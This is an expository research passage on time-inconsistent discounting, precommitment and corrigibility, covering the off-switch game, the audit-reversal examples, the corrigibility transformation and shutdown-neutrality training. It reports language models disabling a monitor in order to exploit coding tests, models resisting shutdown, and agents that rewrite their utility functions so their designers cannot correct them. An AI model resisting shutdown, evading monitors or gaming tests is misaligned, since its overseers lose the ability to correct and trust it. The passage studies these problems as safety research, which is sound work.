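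One reason to prefer equilibrium plans to resolute ones is that events may not go as the agent expected when it made its plan. This is a good objection to following a fixed list of actions, but it is weaker against a resolute agent as Skalse and Abate define it, because that agent can respond to events and only keeps its original discount weights. The objection is somewhat stronger if those weights reflected beliefs, such as an estimate of risk, that later turn out to be wrong.

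### Agents that learn to bind themselves

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, asked whether an agent could learn to remove a tempting option in advance. Their simulated agent chose between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps. A hundred steps before that choice, it could take a path that offered only the larger reward, without penalty. The agent averaged the values of 1,000 exponential learners with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, which weights a reward t steps away by about 1/(1+t).

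After training, the agent favoured the smaller reward by 5.2 to 1 when it faced the choice, but it favoured the binding path over the free choice by 2.3 to 1. This follows from the hyperbolic formula. At the choice, the smaller reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the larger 50/51 = 0.98, but a hundred steps earlier they are worth 10/102 = 0.10 and 50/151 = 0.33. By the same formula, the agent prefers to bind itself only if it can do so more than about ten steps ahead. Pigeons in experiments from the 1970s also became more willing to switch off a tempting option when they could do it further in advance.

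None of the 1,000 learners changes its own ranking, so any learner that prefers the smaller reward at the time of the choice also prefers to keep the choice open. The impatient learners supply most of the smaller reward's value, but discounting over a hundred steps shrinks their estimates to almost nothing, so the average then depends mostly on the patient learners.

Three other models of hyperbolic discounting did not bind themselves. In these models, the earlier state inherits a single value from the later one. If the smaller reward has the higher value at the choice, so does the state that offers it. Discounting both states over the same delay keeps them in that order, so the agent never has a reason to avoid the choice. However, *Discounting of reward sequences* reports unpublished simulations in which one of these models did bind itself after a small change to how it tracked the remaining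 reward. An agent may therefore not need a large set of separate learners to bind itself.

The learned behaviour was also fragile. In another test, reducing the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 removed it, although the discount curve barely changed. Raising the highest discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored it, because the learner with that factor dominates the average at long delays. Designers who cap the highest discount factor to keep learning stable, as Fedus and colleagues did, might unintentionally stop an agent from binding itself.

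This agent learned the value of the free choice from what it actually did there, without reasoning about its future self, and this made it act like a sophisticated agent. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, note that nobody knows how far precommitment in general depends on insight into one's later impulses. An agent that relies on experience alone would have to give in to a temptation many times before it learned to avoid it, and might have no protection against temptation in an unfamiliar task.

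### What binding is worth in examples A and B

In example A, the attention-limited agent plans to wait for a utility of 3 but takes a utility of 2 when it becomes available, sixteen periods sooner. Ten periods before that, a sophisticated version of this agent knows that it will end up with the smaller reward, which it values at 0.85. If it could bind itself to wait, it would get the larger reward, which it values at 1.31, so binding is worth about 0.46 to it.

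Wang considers only non-negative rewards, so the model does not directly describe an agent that takes an immediate loss in exchange for a binding device. The agent could instead give up part of the larger, later reward. It would accept a cut from 3 to about 2.56, at which point being bound and being free are both worth 0.85.

The value of binding depends on how far ahead the agent can do it. One period ahead, the agent already prefers the smaller reward and would refuse to bind itself. Two periods ahead, binding is worth only about 0.01. Its value peaks at about 0.53 some twenty periods ahead, then declines as both rewards become too distant to get much attention.

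In example B, binding makes the agent less patient. Ten periods before the smaller reward arrives, the agent values that reward, which has a utility of 4, at 0.104. It values a reward with a utility of 5 three periods later at 0.045. It foresees that it will later choose to wait for the larger reward, so it would bind itself to the smaller one, and would accept a reduction in that reward from 4 to about 3.3 to do this. When the smaller reward arrives, the agent values waiting for the larger one at 4.57, so it regrets having bound itself.

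Each self's choice is right by its own weights. But if every utility counts in full whenever it arrives, binding raises the agent's total from 2 to 3 in example A and lowers it from 5 to 4 in example B, even if the act of binding itself loses no utility. A designer cannot assume that giving such an agent a way to bind itself will make it more patient. If all the agent's evaluation windows end on the same date, it can switch only from the smaller, sooner reward to the larger, later one, so it would only ever want to bind itself to the smaller one.

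### Foreseeing a shift of attention

To judge what binding is worth, an agent has to predict how it will divide its attention later. An agent that knew its own λ, default discount factors and evaluation windows could calculate this from Wang's formula. But if it is wrong about any of them, it can fail to predict a reversal. If the agent in example A believed its λ was 0.5 instead of 1, it would expect to keep its plan and would see no need to bind itself.

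The agent would also need to know whether its attention carries over from one decision to the next. In Wang's spending problem, an agent with memory, whose old attention weights become its new defaults, overspends and would want a maximum on its spending. Without memory, it slightly underspends and would want a minimum. Wang's agents set neither limit because they are naive, meaning they choose whichever plan looks best at the time without allowing for later changes. A sophisticated agent with memory would have a harder problem, since today's plan sets tomorrow's defaults. It might choose a plan partly to steer its later attention.

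An agent may need attention to predict its future preferences. It has to imagine both the rewards and how it will weigh them on each later date, and Wang's model does not include any attention this takes. If attention is scarce enough to distort the value of distant rewards, the agent may have little left for predicting the distortion. Naivety is therefore the more plausible assumption, unless the agent can learn from its past reversals.

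The two-head agent described earlier could learn in this way. It values a plan at N/Z, the ratio of two separately learned sums. If both heads evaluate what the agent actually does, the ratio in example A is higher for the binding path when the choice is ten periods ahead, but higher for the smaller reward at the choice itself. Like the 1,000 learners, the agent keeps more than one number for each state, so its ranking can change over the delay and it can learn to bind itself.

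### Reminders in place of restrictions

An agent might not have to remove a tempting option if it can change how it will see that option later. In example A, the agent chooses the smaller reward because that reward is alone in its window. If the agent leaves itself a note listing the sixteen empty periods that follow the smaller reward, the note extends the window, as in the hidden-zero effect. The smaller reward then loses value, and the agent waits for the larger one, worth 1.67. Listing just two of the empty periods would be enough, since that lowers the smaller reward's value from 2 to 1.57.

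A note leaves both options open, which is useful if the larger reward later becomes unavailable. But the note works only if the agent reads it and attends to those periods when choosing. In the hidden-zero experiments, the researchers reworded the options participants were choosing between, so the results do not show whether a reminder written long before the choice would have the same effect.

In example B, no such note can hold the agent to its plan. Listing the empty periods after the smaller reward would make that reward less attractive. Listing empty periods after the larger reward has almost no effect, because the impatient default gives them very little weight. Even an endless list would lower the larger reward's value only from 4.57 to 4.54, while the smaller reward is worth 4. Restating later outcomes can therefore replace binding when the agent plans to wait, but not when it plans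 to avoid waiting.

### Removing an option and keeping a promise

In their 2010 paper, Kurth-Nelson and Redish use the word precommitment for actions that restrict a later choice, and distinguish it from willpower. Their 2012 review uses it more broadly, for anything from flushing cigarettes down the toilet to making a promise to oneself. Flushing the cigarettes removes the option to smoke them, whereas an agent that has made a promise still has both options and must choose to keep its word.

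When the smaller reward arrives in example A, breaking a promise to wait is worth 2 and keeping it is worth 1.67. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and see no point in making the promise unless it also arranged a penalty for breaking it. An immediate reward that is alone in its window counts in full, so the penalty would need to take more than 0.33 off the smaller reward's utility. Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention the website stickK, which works this way by sending users' money to a charity or another recipient if they miss a goal.

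The penalty has to come soon after the temptation. The agent in the gym example needs a penalty of more than 1 if it comes as the agent leaves, but more than 11 if it comes ten steps later, because the agent gives a penalty ten steps away only 1/11 of its full weight. The agent must also be unable to cancel the penalty or talk the collector out of enforcing it, since otherwise it has only made another promise.

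A resolute agent needs no penalty to keep a promise, because it ignores its present weights. The two-head agent could do this in example A by continuing to score its options with the value it first gave its best plan, but at every later step it would have to refrain from recalculating that value. Unless its design fixes the value, or it can fix the value by rewriting its own utility function, being resolute is also a promise that it must choose to keep.

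Bundling can give a later self its own reason to keep a promise. The agent treats its current choice as also settling similar choices in the future. Suppose the hyperbolic agent that must choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday will face the same choice again a week later. On the first Tuesday, taking the smaller reward both times is worth 16 + 2 = 18, while waiting both times is worth 15 + 3.3 = 18.3, so an agent that bundles the choices waits. But giving in today and waiting next week is worth 19.3, more than either, so bundling works only if the agent believes that giving in once would lead it to give in again.

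Wang's agent has less reason to make an exception. If the choice in example A comes up again after seventeen periods, taking the smaller reward both times is worth 0.96 and waiting both times is worth 1.67. Taking the smaller reward now and waiting the next time is worth only 1.26, because the long wait for the final reward draws attention away from the immediate one. This agent is more likely to fail by forgetting the second choice. If it considers only the current choice, the smaller reward is worth 2 again, and the agent takes it.

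## Accepting oversight and correction

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. They wanted an agent that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and keeps these properties as it changes. Shutdown or alteration usually stops an agent from achieving its current goal, which gives it a reason to avoid both. Time inconsistency adds another problem, because an agent's attitude to a correction can change between the day its operators announce the correction and the day they carry it out.

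### The off-switch game and its critics

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a solution based on uncertainty, the off-switch game. Suppose an agent wants whatever a human wants, but does not know whether the human would value an action at 4 or −6. If both are equally likely, acting is worth −1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 2 on average, because the human knows the action's value and will allow it only when it is worth 4. The agent therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch.

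An agent loses this reason to accept shutdown if it is wrong about what it should be uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates these values as 2 or 54. That agent prefers the risky action in either case, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases combined.

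Carey adds that a wrong discount rate can cause related problems, but gives no example. Suppose an agent that keeps running gains 2 now and loses 50 in twenty steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the loss counts for 6.1, so shutting down is better. With γ = 0.8, it counts for only 0.6, and the agent would rather continue even if it fully believed the human's warning.

Too much patience can also be a problem. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), proved that when an agent is in a situation unlike its training and its discount factor γ is high enough, any reward function that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours staying on. Swapping the rewards of two states produces this counterpart. Patience matters because an agent that stays on can collect a reward repeatedly. Suppose shutdown brings a reward of 1 at the next step,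 while staying on brings nothing for five steps and then 1 at every step. Staying on is worth 5.9 times as much as shutdown with γ = 0.9, but only 0.06 times as much with γ = 0.5.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, and they use this assumption to conclude that agents will probably avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption because an agent that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can tell little about what an agent will do from what most rearrangements of its values would favour.

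Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. This holds however patient the agent is. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change the agent's preference, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the agent cares about respecting it. One of the six conditions is that the agent chooses by backward induction, which a naive agent does not do, unlike a sophisticated one. The theorem therefore does not settle how a naive agent with changing preferences would behave.

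### Agreeing to an audit and then refusing it

Suppose an agent's operators plan to audit it. If it refuses, it keeps a benefit with a utility of 2 on the day of the audit. If it accepts, it loses that benefit but gains a utility of 3 sixteen periods later, when its operators trust it with more work. These are the rewards in example A, so the agent agrees to the audit ten periods ahead but refuses on the day. Its agreement was sincere, so checking its sincerity would not have revealed the problem.

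The argument assumes that refusing brings its reward sooner than accepting does, that the agent stops considering the consequences of refusing sooner than those of accepting, and that it is free to refuse when the time comes. Changing any of these conditions can remove the reversal. For example, if the reward for accepting arrived within ten periods of the audit, the agent would accept as it had promised.

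Example B shows the opposite pattern. The agent gets a utility of 4 if it refuses, or 5 three periods later if it accepts. It is impatient by default, so it plans to refuse when asked ten periods ahead, but it accepts when the time comes. Operators who relied on its early answer would prepare for resistance unnecessarily.

The best objection to the worrying version is that refusal may not bring the earlier reward. Resisting shutdown usually takes time and resources now, and its benefit is the chance to keep working later. If refusing is the larger, later option, both patterns reverse.

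| Attention settings and utilities | Refusing pays sooner | Refusing pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | Agrees in advance, then refuses | Plans to refuse, then accepts |
| Example B | Plans to refuse, then accepts | Agrees in advance, then refuses |

Time inconsistency therefore makes an agent's advance answer about whether it will accept an audit less reliable, but does not make refusal more likely in general. Consistency does not make an agent corrigible either, since an exponential discounter that plans to refuse an audit will still refuse when the audit is due.

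### Overseers who enforce the agent's own plan

A sophisticated agent, one that foresees its reversals, might welcome an overseer who holds it to its plan. In the audit version of example A, an overseer who made it go through with the audit would be worth 0.46 to it ten periods ahead. This depends on the agent predicting its reversal correctly and on the overseer enforcing the plan even when the agent later objects.

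But the agent values this overseer only for enforcing its earlier preferences. Suppose the overseer might shut the agent down instead, leaving it with nothing. Ten periods before the audit, the agent values going through with it at 1.31 and refusing it at 0.85, so it would accept the overseer only if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 65 per cent. Two periods before, the chance would have to be above 99 per cent, and one period before, the agent would not accept the overseer at all. An overseer that corrects mistakes in the agent's goals will sometimes have to overrule those earlier preferences, and the need for commitment gives the agent no reason to accept that.

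In the audit version of example B, the same reasoning works against oversight. The agent plans to refuse but foresees that it will later cooperate, so it would welcome something that prevented it from cooperating.

### Rewriting the utility function

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence that could remove its inconsistency by changing its own preferences. It begins by maximising

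Σ_t U(r_t) / (1 + t),

where r_t is the amount of resources it uses t periods from now and U gives the utility of using them. It then replaces this with

Σ_t U(r_t) / (1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the change. In the opening example, an agent that makes the change on Monday has m = 1 on Tuesday, so it still uses Monday's weights and waits as planned.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees its reversals, can easily rewrite its utility function, and judges the change by its present preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy hold that the last assumption is true by definition, because an agent that preferred its future preferences would already have them. That doesn't follow if the agent also has preferences about how it should decide. It might want its later self to be free to choose, much as a person can disagree with a friend's decision without wanting to prevent it.

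Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why the agent might not make the change, at least at first. Its creators may have made the change impossible. It may dislike altering itself, or find that doing so would hurt its other goals. It may be able to bind its later selves in some other way. It may prefer to wait until humans no longer control it, or it may have more urgent things to do. Finally, relativity could leave it without a single measure of elapsed time. Two copies that travelled at different speeds would count different values of m, so their preferences would diverge. The first reason is the most useful to designers because they control it.

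A sophisticated agent that fixes its preferences also has more to lose from shutdown. Ten periods ahead in example A, it would lose 0.85 from a shutdown that left it with nothing and gain 0.46 from a correction that made it wait. If it first fixed its preferences so that it would wait, it would lose 1.31 from the shutdown and gain nothing from the correction, which had been its only reason to want an overseer.

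The new utility function also makes no allowance for the designers finding that the agent's original preferences were wrong. If they later decide that the agent is too impatient and try to change its discounting, it will judge the change by the weights it fixed earlier and count the change as a loss. An exponential discounter would also object to new discount weights, so this conflict is not unique to agents that rewrite themselves. But an agent that has learned to keep its preferences from changing over time may also be able to keep its designers from changing them. Miller and Yampolskiy recommend choosing time-consistent preferences from the start, which removes this reason for self-modification.

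### Rewarding the agent for accepting updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to make an agent accept correction however patient it is. The paper treats the reward function and the discount factor together as the agent's goal, so changing the agent's patience counts as updating its goal. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would always stay the same even with a guarantee that the goal would survive updates sent through designated channels, which means the agent gains nothing by acting to keep its goal.

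The transformation first lets the agent reject any such update without losing reward, so it has no reason to give up reward for another way to avoid updates. It then sets the agent's discount factor to 0 and gives it an immediate reward for each action. This reward equals the total expected from the action under the original goal if the agent rejected all updates, whether or not it actually rejects them. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting updates.

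The table applies this to a simplified version of one of Hudson's gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves between squares. A target worth 32 is four steps away, and γ is 0.95 under the original goal. On the way, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a shutdown request, which an eight-step detour would prevent. Accepting the request earns a bonus of 8.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
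|---|---|---|
| Go directly and reject shutdown | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 2.6 | 34.1 |
| Take the detour, ready to reject | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Take the detour, ready to accept | 21.2 | 29.2 |

The transformed agent goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if the request comes. In Hudson's full experiment, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one version of the environment and 92 per cent in the other, about as often as the requests arrived. Agents trained in other ways accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs.

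Hudson also tested three open language models on coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1 per cent when the prompt described the transformed goal. This shows that the models could follow a description of the goal, but not that training would make them hold it.

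A changing evaluation window would not by itself make the transformed agent refuse an update. The agent considers only one immediate reward, which gets all its attention, and no earlier periods can drop out. Its task plans could still reverse if Wang's formula supplied the expected totals, but it would accept an update either way because the bonus applies to whichever action it chooses.

### Training agents not to care when shutdown comes

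In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-step life to another, but it chooses at random between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however good either one is.

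In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make two. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. If it lives for one step, allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip and resisting yields 0. If it lives for two, allowing shutdown yields 3 and resisting yields 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley expects this reasoning to apply in almost all situations, because resistance nearly always uses resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

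An attention-limited agent can seem indifferent to shutdown without this training. Suppose λ = 1, δ = 1 and the agent receives a utility of 1 in each of ten periods. The average is 1, whether the agent runs for all ten periods or is shut down after the first and the evaluation window ends there. But changing a single later reward removes this indifference. If one rises to 2, the full ten periods are worth 1.23 and the agent prefers to continue. If one falls to 0, they are worth 0.96 and it prefers early shutdown. If the agent keeps all ten periods in its window even after a shutdown, early shutdown is worth only 0.23. Thornley's agent is meant to stay neutral however much the rewards change.

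Thornley, Roman and colleagues train this neutrality in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. The agent plays a series of identical games without remembering the earlier ones. With two possible lengths and a penalty factor of 0.9, an agent that has chosen the short life three times in a row has its next reward multiplied by 0.85 if it chooses short again and by 1.17 if it chooses long. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as it can within that length.

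In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this method in gridworlds the agents had not seen in training. Two reinforcement-learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while a language model scored 0.96. When an agent chooses between two lengths, a score of 0.75 means it picks one of them about 79 per cent of the time, and 0.96 means about 62 per cent. In a July 2026 revision, they report that the training roughly halved the chance that agents would influence their own shutdown in situations unlike those in training.

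One drawback of the method, Thorstad points out, is that a neutral agent keeps choosing the short life half the time even if the long one would let it collect far more reward. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and measure usefulness as the share of the available reward that the agent collects given the length it chose. Hudson objects that the agent also gives too much weight to unlikely lengths of life, planning as if it would survive a shutdown that it almost certainly won't.

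Time inconsistency also threatens this proposal. Because the agent has no preference between many of its options, a series of trades could lead it to pay for something it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might protect itself by forming preferences between all its options, including preferences about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. This reply is weaker for an attention-limited agent, which may not stick to its plan if it reallocates its attention at every step, unless training also teaches it to do so.

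### When losing a reward makes a plan look better

Two lives that end on the same date remain equal in length as time passes, so the passage of time does not make Thornley's agent start to care when shutdown comes. It can still change how the agent ranks lives of the same length. Limited attention causes a more serious problem, even without the passage of time, because Wang's formula averages rewards. Thornley and Hudson both rely on resistance causing the agent some loss, but under this formula a loss can make a plan look better.

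In Thornley's example, suppose each paperclip has a utility of 1, λ = 1 and δ = 1. If the agent lives for two steps, allowing shutdown produces the sequence [1, 2], worth 1.73, while resisting produces [0, 2], worth 1.76. Losing the first paperclip increases the total value because the agent can give more attention to the next two. Resistance now looks better for a two-step life but worse for a one-step life, so the rule that the agent should allow shutdown when doing so is better for every length of life no longer applies.

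Thornley has a stronger condition for such cases, under which the agent adds the values for all possible lengths and ignores their probabilities. If values at different lengths are on the same scale, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 1.73 = 2.73 and resisting scores 0 + 1.76 = 1.76, so the agent still allows shutdown. The simpler rule also favors allowing shutdown if the agent can use the saved resources to make a third paperclip in the second step. For a two-step life, [0, 3] is worth 2.86, more than the 1.76 from resisting, and for a one-step life the two options are equal.

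In Hudson's method, the bonus would still favour accepting updates. But the agent is discouraged from preventing them in advance by the value it would lose under its original goal. If that value were calculated with Wang's formula, some of these losses could become gains. The problem arises when attention moves easily. It does not arise at λ = 10, where losing the first paperclip lowers the value of the two-step life from 1.52 to 1.10, as an ordinary discounter would expect. Neither Thornley nor Hudson considers agents that average their rewards in this way, and Hudson defines the original goal with exponential discounting.

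### Experiments on discounting and shutdown

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the way an agent discounts predicts its acceptance of shutdown or correction. Researchers have measured the time preferences of language models and tested whether models comply with shutdown, but in separate studies.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. The large effects of wording suggest that the models were often unsure which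 instruction took priority, and this uncertainty could lead them to resist without any preference about the future.

Hudson's gridworld experiment comes closer, because the agents that accepted shutdown had a discount factor of 0 and the others had 0.95. But the transformation also changed their rewards and added the bonus, so the result does not show the effect of the discount factor alone.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and lets the agent verify that the request is genuine before it decides whether to stop. Researchers could adapt this method to test for reversals by announcing the shutdown many steps ahead, asking the agent whether it will comply, and then making the request when the time comes. They could vary the length of notice and whether the benefits of continuing come early or late, and compare the results with a separate measure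 of the same agent's discounting. A control group with the same notice but no early question would show whether giving an answer in advance makes an agent more likely to comply.
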